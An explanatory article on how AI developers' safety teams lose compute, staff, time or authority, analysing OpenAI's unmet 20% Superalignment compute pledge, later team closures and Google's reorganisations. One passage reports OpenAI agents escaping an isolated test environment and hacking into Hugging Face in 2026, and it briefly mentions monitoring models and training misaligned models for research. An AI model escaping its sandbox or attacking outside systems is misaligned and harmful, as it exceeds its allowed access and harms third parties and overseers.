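# AI safety teams that lose resources or priority, and how to judge a developer's safety commitments

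## What safety teams do and what they compete for

A safety team is a named group inside a developer (a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI) whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm those models could do. The company supplies nearly everything the team works with, including salaries, access to unreleased models, a chance to raise concerns before a launch, and compute (the processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips, used to train, study and run models). Since 2020, members of these teams have repeatedly said that their employer denied them something it had promised or implied. The companies have usually replied that they moved the work rather than cut it, or that the dispute had another cause. Which side is right matters to outsiders because they have to rely on developers' safety promises and can rarely check them.

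### The kinds of team

Alignment researchers study how to make a model behave as its makers intend and stay open to human oversight. OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023, worked on an extreme version of this problem, which was how to control future systems more capable than all humans combined. Alignment research is largely experimental, and the experiments need chips to train and run models. In December 2023, for example, the team published results on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, according to a person familiar with the team. Alignment research also needs patience from company leaders, because it may contribute nothing to the next product.

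Evaluators of catastrophic risk ask what a model could help someone do, or could do by itself. OpenAI created its Preparedness team for this in 2023. According to the news site The Decoder, the team covered persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. Evaluators need specialists in those fields, a nearly final version of the model, enough time to test it before launch, and someone with the power to act on a bad result.

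A third group builds filters, classifiers and monitors that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, or raise an alarm when it does. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* lists child safety, private information, deepfakes and elections among its concerns. Since 2026 the company has also used similar tools to monitor its own models at work. Infosecurity Magazine, in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, describes a system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Work on safeguards is closely tied to the product, and executives can see its purpose, but monitoring uses chips for as long as the models run.

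Responsibility and ethics teams traditionally deal with bias, privacy and the social effects of a product, but a team's name is a poor guide to its work. Google's responsibility team, which had about 90 people in August 2026, also assesses whether the company's Gemini models raise chemical, biological or nuclear risks, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article for the Russian technology site iXBT. A team that does this needs access to models in development and some independence from anyone who would prefer it to find little risk.

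The last kind of safety team is a small group that advises the leadership on the company's mission, or on whether the company and the world are ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system about as capable as a person. OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams were examples. These teams need hardly any compute, but they do need leaders who will listen and permission to say unwelcome things. They are probably the easiest teams to close because no product depends on them.

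### What a developer has to divide

Training runs, research experiments and paying customers all share one supply of chips. Kahn reports that OpenAI managers reassess the compute budget every quarter, and that between these reviews researchers can request extra capacity, called "flex" compute, for new projects. A safety experiment therefore competes with uses whose payoff is much easier to state, such as a stronger model by a certain date or more customers served this month.

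Safety can also take priority, at least for a while. In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-source AI models. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards; California's attorney general later sued the company, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI also let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, KJZZ reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

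By 18 August OpenAI had paused some of its frontier work and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It later said that suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in publicizing this sacrifice, but the claim is plausible because rivals can catch up while a developer pauses.

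Safety teams also compete with other groups for posts, and many safety researchers could equally well work on making models more capable. This competition intensifies when a company wants to look lean. TNW reports in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business ahead of an expected stock-market listing. Whether he counted safety work among the side quests is unknown.

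The conflict is clearest over launch dates, because safety testing takes time and delays the product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees, and external release, and requires a safety review before a model enters the next stage. The company concedes that its new requirements slow down releases.

Safety teams also compete for authority over decisions, which in practice usually means a guaranteed hearing rather than a veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Someone has to weigh risks against benefits, so this arrangement is not improper in itself, but the executives who do so are also responsible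 for revenue.

Safety and product work do not always conflict. On the day of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, OpenAI argued that safety should be part of development from the start and that safety work had always happened across the company. According to TNW, warnings can pile up unread in a central team, while analysts who sit beside the engineers may catch a problem sooner. A smaller named team on an organisation chart can therefore mean that the developer does more safety work than before, or that it has scattered the team among managers with launch deadlines and lost the work altogether.

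### Four things a team can lose

Complaints about neglect often run together losses that call for different evidence.

A safety team loses compute when it gets less processing capacity than its employer promised or its work requires. Budgets and records of refused requests would prove the loss, but companies normally keep both private.

Staff losses are more visible. People resign or accept transfers, managers dismiss them or leave posts empty, and sometimes a company closes the team. The number of departures is easier to establish than the cause. Fortune (2024) named eight people, including the cofounder John Schulman, who had left OpenAI while many staff were leaving its AGI safety work, but the list does not show whether the company pushed them out, failed to keep them or lost them to better offers.

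When a safety team loses time, it usually has a shorter testing window, the period between a model being ready to test and its release. A team can have all the chips and people it asked for and still receive the model too late to find problems. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4.

Authority is the vaguest of the four and arguably the most important. It includes access to unreleased models, a place in the launch decision, a reporting line to someone senior and the freedom to speak to outsiders. In 2024 Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams would move into DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In 2026 Google announced that its responsibility team would leave DeepMind for the global affairs organisation. That brought the team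 closer to lobbying and public policy, and some people inside the company worried about its independence, as DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). By Google's 2024 reasoning, being further from the models is also a disadvantage.

Google's answer in 2026 included an assurance about compute and headcount, which may well be accurate but does not address concerns about independence. The same mismatch can favour the person complaining, when a researcher describes losing an argument as though the company had taken away resources.

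### Two kinds of commitment

Developers make two kinds of public promises about safety, which fail in different ways. A resource commitment is a promise of a set amount of compute, staff or money. The best-known example is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem assigned to its Superalignment team. A process commitment is a promise to take a step, such as a test or a review, before training or releasing a model. For example, OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model with "High" capability, one of the danger levels it defines, until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

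Judging the compute pledge requires two figures, the amount given and the total to divide it by. For the deployment rule, one needs to know whether the company took the step, how thoroughly it did so, and who decided that "sufficiently" was satisfied. A developer could keep every process commitment with an under-resourced team that runs each required test badly, or provide all the promised chips and ignore what the researchers found with them.

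Many statements about safety resources are too vague to count as commitments. In May 2024 OpenAI said that its investment in safety "will only increase over time", and after the Hugging Face attack it spoke of "investing significantly more". Neither statement gives an amount, so outsiders could not show that the company broke its word. Its more specific promises since then are mostly about process. In November 2026, for instance, it signed agreements with four outside evaluators who will get "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

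In 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. As Xataka explained in *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, this figure is not the share of its chips, budget or researchers that the company gives to alignment. It is also unrelated to the company's 2023 pledge.

### The main episodes, 2020 to 2026

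Most of the table's entries concern OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI treats safety staff worse than its rivals do, because it has had more named safety teams to close than most developers, and former employees who were willing to talk. The last row concerns three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed. They say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) presents both sides.

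| Date | Developer | Team | Loss alleged | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 – Feb 2021 | Google | Ethical AI | Staff (both leaders); authority over publication | One leader resigned, the other broke conduct rules |
| Mar 2023 | Microsoft | Ethics and Society | Staff | Responsible-AI work continues elsewhere in the company |
| Nov 2023 | Meta | Responsible AI | Staff, through transfers | Members will continue such work in other teams |
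| May 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment | Compute, then the team itself | No reply to Kahn; leaders wrote of "elevating our safety work" |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | AGI Readiness | Staff; authority | Supported the team leader's decision to leave |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Safety testers | Time | Automation allows "a good balance", in The Decoder |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Mission Alignment | Staff | Routine reorganisation |
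| Jul – Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Preparedness | Authority, through division of the work | "We have not disbanded" the team, to TNW |
| Aug – Sep 2026 | Google | Responsibility | Authority (independence) | Assurance on compute and headcount |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Three safety employees | Staff; authority (contact with outsiders) | They broke rules on sensitive information, to Forlini |

### Questions for a judge of such a report

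Anyone assessing a new complaint of this kind can take the questions in a fixed order, because each answer limits what they can conclude from the next.

1. What did the developer promise? The exact words matter, and so does their kind: an amount, a step, or only a warm intention.
2. What did it give? The answer has to be in the same units as the promise. A larger headcount does not settle a dispute about chips.
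3. Could the team use what it got? Compute that arrives after the deadline, or without access to the model in question, may satisfy an accountant and help no researcher.
4. How do we know? A budget document, a named witness, several anonymous ones and a company spokesperson deserve different weights. Kahn's sources withheld their names because they feared for their jobs or for their shares in the company, which explains the anonymity but leaves readers unable to check who they were.
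5. What follows? A broken promise of compute may justify doubt about the developer's next promise of compute. Whether it also justifies doubt about a promised safety test depends on who made each decision, and on what it would have cost the company to keep its word.

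## The promise of 20% of compute to OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to research on controlling superintelligent AI, and less than a year later it closed the team it had created for that research. This is the best-documented dispute over safety resources so far. OpenAI's exact words are public, two former employees have complained under their own names, and others have given reporters details anonymously. The former employees and anonymous sources agree that the team got much less than it expected. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is less clear, because the company never explained how to calculate the 20%, and it later disagreed with its critics about who was supposed to get it.

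### The announcement

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced the team on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*. Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist, would lead the team with Leike, its head of alignment. Leike wrote on Twitter that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

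Leike and Sutskever set themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. They thought the usual training methods would stop working on such systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and Leike and Sutskever did not expect people to do that reliably for a system far smarter than they are.

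The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. To prepare for this, the team would find ways for AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods detected them. Scaling up the automated researcher's work would presumably need many more chips than these preparatory experiments.

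OpenAI stated the compute pledge twice in the post that introduced the Superalignment team. In the sentence introducing the team, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which on its own suggests that the compute was for the team. Further down, it promised the same fraction "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". There it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected "many teams to contribute", so the pledge could also mean compute for any team working on the problem.

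OpenAI did not specify a number of chips or a schedule. The phrase "secured to date" is also unclear. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was running in July 2023, or it could also include chips it had contracted to receive later. The South China Morning Post reported the pledge as a share of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if future deliveries counted. People were already repeating the pledge without its limits. Leike, for example, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported.

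### The refused requests

Kahn's May 2024 investigation is still the most detailed account of the team's trouble getting chips. It drew on half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's share of the regular quarterly budget was far smaller, and executives routinely rejected its requests for extra "flex" capacity. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

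One source told Kahn that OpenAI never had a clear metric for the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. This weakens the complaint somewhat, because a team that did not know how much compute it was due could not say exactly how much it was denied. But it also reflects badly on OpenAI's management, who, if the source is right, never settled the question despite having a chance to do so at every quarterly review.

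A member of the team had given a similar account to TechCrunch, a technology news site, a few days earlier. According to the extract that OODA Loop carried, this person said the company had promised the team 20% of its compute but often refused requests for a fraction of that amount, which blocked the team's work. The same person may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not have seven separate sources.

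Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to fire Altman and had given him the news. He soon said he deeply regretted his part in it, but he lost his board seat and never returned to work. Some press reports said he was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this. They believed the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

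The two versions suggest different causes. If the refusals became more frequent after November, the cause was probably the team leader's defeat in a power struggle. If the team was short of chips from the start, OpenAI probably made the promise without setting aside the resources to keep it.

When the team's leaders resigned, commenters on the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024) argued over the same question. One called Superalignment "safety-washing", meant to make the company look responsible. Another thought that OpenAI contained competing factions. In this view, the people who cared most about safety wanted the team, the others accepted it as a compromise or for publicity, and the balance of power later shifted. The faction theory better fits the account of Kahn's five sources, and it does not require anyone to have lied in July 2023.

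### The end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, writing that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Leike left the same week and was much more critical. In a thread on X on 17 May, he wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point", according to CNN (2024).

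His comments about compute were fairly mild. He wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do, but he gave no figure and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge. His main complaint was about the company's direction. He thought that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he wanted OpenAI to spend far more of its effort on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects of AI on society.

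It briefly looked as if John Schulman would take over the team. Kahn reports that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. The team had lasted about ten and a half months of its planned four years.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and described an approach to safety that relied more on testing the models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. They did not answer the complaint about compute. Judging by their reply, one possible defence is that OpenAI's leaders had come to think other safety work was a better use of the chips. Companies may change their minds about research, but a four-year pledge is worth little if it lapses as soon as managers prefer to use the compute elsewhere. OpenAI also did not say it was withdrawing the pledge.

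In September 2024 a second former employee, William Saunders, made the complaint under his own name. Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". He gave no figures either, and "resources" could mean staff as well as chips. His explanation fits Leike's resignation better than Sutskever's, because Sutskever's break with Altman is enough to explain his departure.

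### The New Yorker's figure

Leike and Saunders establish on the record that the team was short of resources, but the size of the shortfall is known only from anonymous sources. The only percentage they have given was published almost two years after the team closed, in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and others about Altman's alleged deceptions, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi reproduces its main passages on Superalignment in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team, or closely with it, told Farrow and Marantz that it actually had between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips.

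This figure and the promised 20% are shares of different totals. The four people were talking about the company's compute as a whole, whereas OpenAI had promised a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had tripled by the time of the estimate, for example, 1 to 2% of the new total would have equalled 3 to 6% of the 2023 amount. The quoted passage doesn't date the estimate, so we can't properly correct for any growth. If the four people were counting chips, the team's share of the actual processing was probably smaller than 1 to 2%, because its older chips were slower.

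The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but its denial, as quoted, does not address the estimate of 1 to 2%.

Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati about the compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this is accurate, it may matter more than the percentage, because a senior executive privately considered the pledge unrealistic while it was still official policy. She also presumably took the pledge to mean more than 5% of OpenAI's 2023 compute each year, since a growing company could easily have spared that much. This evidence comes from a report of a private conversation, and the quoted passage includes no comment from Murati.

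The promise was useful to OpenAI even if the team never got the compute. The New Yorker put the compute's potential value at more than a billion dollars, and Leike told its reporters that "it was a pretty effective retention tool". thezvi, who is angriest about this part of the story, argues that the company proposed the commitment itself, let people act on it, and then told them it had never been realistic. His objection is a good one, since a researcher who turned down another job because of the pledge would have lost that opportunity whatever OpenAI later said about the 20%.

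### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about safety and employment practices at OpenAI, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). They asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage safety research was getting. Their paraphrase of the pledge left out the limit to compute secured by July 2023, which made the promise bigger, and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made it easier to keep.

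Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI did not have to give one. The next day Altman wrote on X that, "as we said last july", the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

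Altman's version differed somewhat from what OpenAI had said in July 2023, when it announced the pledge together with the new team and committed the compute to the problem that the team was to solve. In the same post, OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on other risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Altman's version would let OpenAI count those efforts towards the 20%.

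OpenAI could reasonably count compute that other teams used for superintelligence alignment, because it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. Kahn's sources and the New Yorker's described what one team received, and they may not have known how much the rest of the company was using. But if other teams were using most of the promised compute for this purpose, OpenAI could have said so in response to the complaint, and neither Kwon nor Altman is reported to have done that.

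### What 20% could have meant

The following calculation is an illustration and does not use OpenAI's real figures. Let C be the company's yearly compute in 2023, and suppose that its compute triples every year. Over four years it then has C, 3C, 9C and 27C, or 40C in total. The pledge could mean any of these amounts:

| Promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 40C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
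| 5% of C a year | 0.05C | 0.05C | 0.05C | 0.05C | 0.2C | 0.5% |
| 20% of C each year | 0.2C | 0.2C | 0.2C | 0.2C | 0.8C | 2% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 0.2C | 0.6C | 1.8C | 5.4C | 8C | 20% |

The largest of these promises is forty times the smallest, but that gap depends on the assumed growth in compute. If compute only doubled each year, the four-year total would be 15C, and the promises would be 1.3%, 5.3% and 20% of it.

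The 5% version makes sense if "compute" means an amount of processing. OpenAI would take one year's processing at the 2023 level and give the team a fifth of it, spread over four years. The version with 20% of C each year makes sense if "compute" means chips. OpenAI would set aside a fifth of the chips it has and let the researchers use them for four years. This is perhaps the most natural reading of compute that a company has "secured". A fifth of each year's compute is hard to reconcile with the words "to date", although Altman came close to promising it in his 2024 post, if the post is taken literally.

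The New Yorker's sources put the team's share at 1 to 2% of the company's compute. That is 0.01C to 0.02C in the first year, when the company has C, or a yearly rate of 0.03C to 0.06C if the company's compute had already reached 3C when the sources made their estimate. The next table compares both possibilities with what OpenAI owed at the time, assuming the pledge was to the team. It includes the schedule that Kahn's source mentioned, with most of the compute in the fourth year.

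| Promise | Owed in year 1 | Did 1–2% of C meet it? | Did 1–2% of 3C meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of C a year | 0.05C | No | Possibly, near the top of the range |
| 20% of C each year | 0.2C | No | No |
| 20% of each year's compute | 0.2C | No | No (0.6C a year owed by then) |
| 1–2% of C a year, most in year 4 | 0.01C–0.02C | Yes | Yes |

If OpenAI owed the team 20% of each year's compute, the sources' complaint holds easily, because the team was getting between a twentieth and a tenth of that. The complaint also holds if OpenAI owed 20% of C each year, because even on the more generous estimate the team was getting less than a third of that amount. On this second reading, however, growth in OpenAI's compute would eventually have brought the team's total up to the promised amount. A steady 2% of the company's compute over four years comes to 0.8C, the same total as 20% of C each year.

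If the promise meant 5% of C a year, the New Yorker's investigation supports the complaint better than Kahn's does. Kahn's sources said that the team never got close to 20% of the 2023 compute, but that would not be a breach, because the team was not due 20% until the end of the fourth year. The New Yorker's range implies a breach if the company's compute was still near C. If it had already tripled, the team may have been getting roughly the right amount.

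If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody could have proved a breach in 2024. Such a schedule would not have been absurd, because the team planned to build an automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute afterwards. It would also have taken only a small share of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI had delivered 1 or 2% of C in each of the first three years, it would still owe between 0.14C and 0.17C, or about 0.5 to 0.6% of its compute in a year when it had 27C. But Kahn's source said that the company never told the team which schedule applied, so a plan to deliver most of the compute late would be hard to distinguish from an excuse for not delivering it.

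All of these schedules assume that the team continued to exist. If it received 2% of C a year, it had received less than 0.02C by the time OpenAI closed it, which is under a tenth of the smallest total in the first table. If it received 2% of 3C a year from the start, it had received a little over a quarter of that total. So if OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team, it broke the promise under every calculation, either by giving too little each year or by closing the team before delivering the rest.

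If the promise covered superintelligence alignment work by any team at OpenAI, whether the company has kept it depends on how much compute other teams have used for that work since July 2023, and the sources give figures for only one team. If all safety work counts, as Altman wrote in 2024, the smallest version of the pledge requires only half a percent of OpenAI's compute over four years in this example, and the company could hardly fail to keep it. The four years end in July 2027. To show that it has kept the promise, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that has since gone to this research.

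## How to tell a reorganisation from a cut: OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, it gave the remaining members other jobs in the company. It has since closed two smaller teams in the same way and put its safety staff under a research executive. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this. Critics tend to see these events as cuts, while OpenAI usually calls them reorganisation. Neither a report that a team was disbanded nor a denial is enough to tell which it was, because a company can keep a team's name and give its members other work.

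### Five things to check

It helps to ignore the team's name at first and look for changes in five other things:

1. Posts: how many people had safety as their main job before the change, and how many have it a few months later? Resignations matter less here than posts the company leaves empty.
2. Compute: did the work keep its processing capacity, and who now has to ask for it? A researcher who joins a product team may need chips from a manager with a launch date to meet.
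3. Reporting line: who hires and promotes the safety staff, and who can overrule them?
4. Mandate: does a named person still have to answer the question that the team existed to answer?
5. Published output: does the company still publish the kind of research and test results that the team produced? These include system cards, the reports on a model's testing that developers often release with it.

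If only the reporting line has changed, "reorganisation" is a fair description, though it may still be a bad reorganisation. If the company has reduced the team's posts or compute, it has made a cut, even if the team still exists. A lost mandate is easy to overlook because everyone can keep their jobs after the old work has stopped. Published output takes the longest to judge. Papers that appear soon after a team closes mostly describe earlier work, and a later drop may reflect stricter publication rules rather than less research.

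### Kokotajlo's headcount

The best-known figure for staff losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. That August he estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*, Fortune). Fortune's headline said nearly half had gone, which fits a loss of about 14 out of 30. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, later changed this to "more than half".

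Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the dangers of future, much more capable systems. He left out the staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models, so his figures do not show that OpenAI lost half of its safety staff. He also said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

Kokotajlo had strong views about OpenAI and had left four months before he gave the estimate. But a group of 30 is small enough for a colleague to know personally, and he still had friends there. Goldman's article also supports his estimate. It names eight people who left, and adding Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo himself brings the total to 11 of the 14 or so departures, if he counted them all. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record but gave no figure.

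The estimate is weaker evidence about the number of posts, because it leaves out anyone OpenAI hired to replace the people who left. Even so, the group probably shrank as a share of the staff, because the company was growing. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 by October 2024. Thirty people would have been about 4% of the staff in November 2023, and 16 would have been just under 1% in October 2024. Even if OpenAI had replaced everyone who left, the share would have fallen to 1.8%. These percentages are rough, since Kokotajlo's two figures and the company's headcounts come from slightly different dates.

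Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products, although he could not give the reasons for every resignation. He described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. If he was right, OpenAI's publications would understate its staff's safety work, so counting papers would not reliably measure a cut.

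### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company and announced that his team would close. In his farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced, he wrote that a group studying the economic effects of AI would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the others would join various teams. Brundage was also helping to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team that Joshua Achiam was building.

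Brundage wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He did not say that OpenAI had deprived his team of resources. He accepted that companies need some limits on publication and had helped to write OpenAI's, but he wrote that for him "the constraints have become too much". OpenAI offered to support his work after he left. His much-quoted statement that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI is also weak evidence of a dispute, because he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree.

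He also wrote that he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. A Twitter commenter quoted in the newsletter concluded that they weren't listening. Another guess in the newsletter is that Brundage may have toned down his criticism to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from joining the company. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has much support beyond the wording of his polite goodbye.

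Brundage's message is most useful for judging what happened to the team's mandate. He said where the economic research and some of the other projects would move, but named no one to take over his own job of telling the leadership how ready the company was. OpenAI could have lost that advice even if it had kept every member of the team.

Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months. Altman announced it on 25 September 2024, and in February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist. Platformer's columnist disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

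Descriptions of the team's work differ, so it is harder to say what OpenAI lost. Platformer reported that the team promoted the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ropek quotes OpenAI as saying the team worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Seven people could promote a mission within a company with few other resources, but making AI systems trustworthy is a research programme, and ending it would be a more serious loss.

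By August 2026 Achiam had also left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Some of Brundage's projects had thus gone to a team that OpenAI later closed and whose head then left the company. OpenAI could truthfully have said both times that the people had moved to other teams, but an outsider can no longer tell who, if anyone, is working on those projects. When a company says it has moved some safety work, it is worth asking a year later who is doing it.

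### The merger with research in July 2026

In July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation that combined safety with research. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research and became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems under her (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

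This was a large change to the reporting line. Stan (2026) explains in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke had been responsible for aligning the models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. She adds that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research executive once in the previous two years. Nobody reported that safety staff had lost posts or chips because of the merger itself.

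Chen told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In a memo to staff, he gave the more practical reason that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had made the safety work harder to coordinate. That is a sensible reason to merge the two groups, but the faster pace also means that the safety teams had less time for each model. A merger would not restore that time, though it might save them some meetings.

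*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. The worry is reasonable because Glaese is now responsible for both testing and research, and if a test threatens to delay a model, she may settle the conflict before anyone above her hears of it. But Glaese had been head of alignment, so OpenAI also gave a safety researcher more power over research. Her decisions will show which effect matters more, but few are likely to become public.

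Other changes made the summer harder to interpret. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July. Wired later described a "messy reorganization" of the teams responsible for aligning the company's most powerful models, according to Axios. But the heads of revenue and operations left that summer too, and Business Insider counted 12 executive departures by mid-August. One of Axios's sources called the exits an overdue removal of weak leaders. The source was speaking about executives in general, not Heidecke or Agarwal in particular, but the remark shows why a list of departing safety leaders proves little by itself. To show that OpenAI treated safety worse than other areas, one would have to find that safety leaders left at a higher rate than their colleagues, or that the company was slower to replace them.

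### The Preparedness dispute

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July 2026 and gave responsibility for subjects such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. Other outlets repeated the story, including the Italian news agency Adnkronos in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. OpenAI then sent several of them the same denial. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

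In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its article and said it understood that the only change was a new job for Dylan Scandinaro, the team's head. TNW kept its original text but added the denial and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

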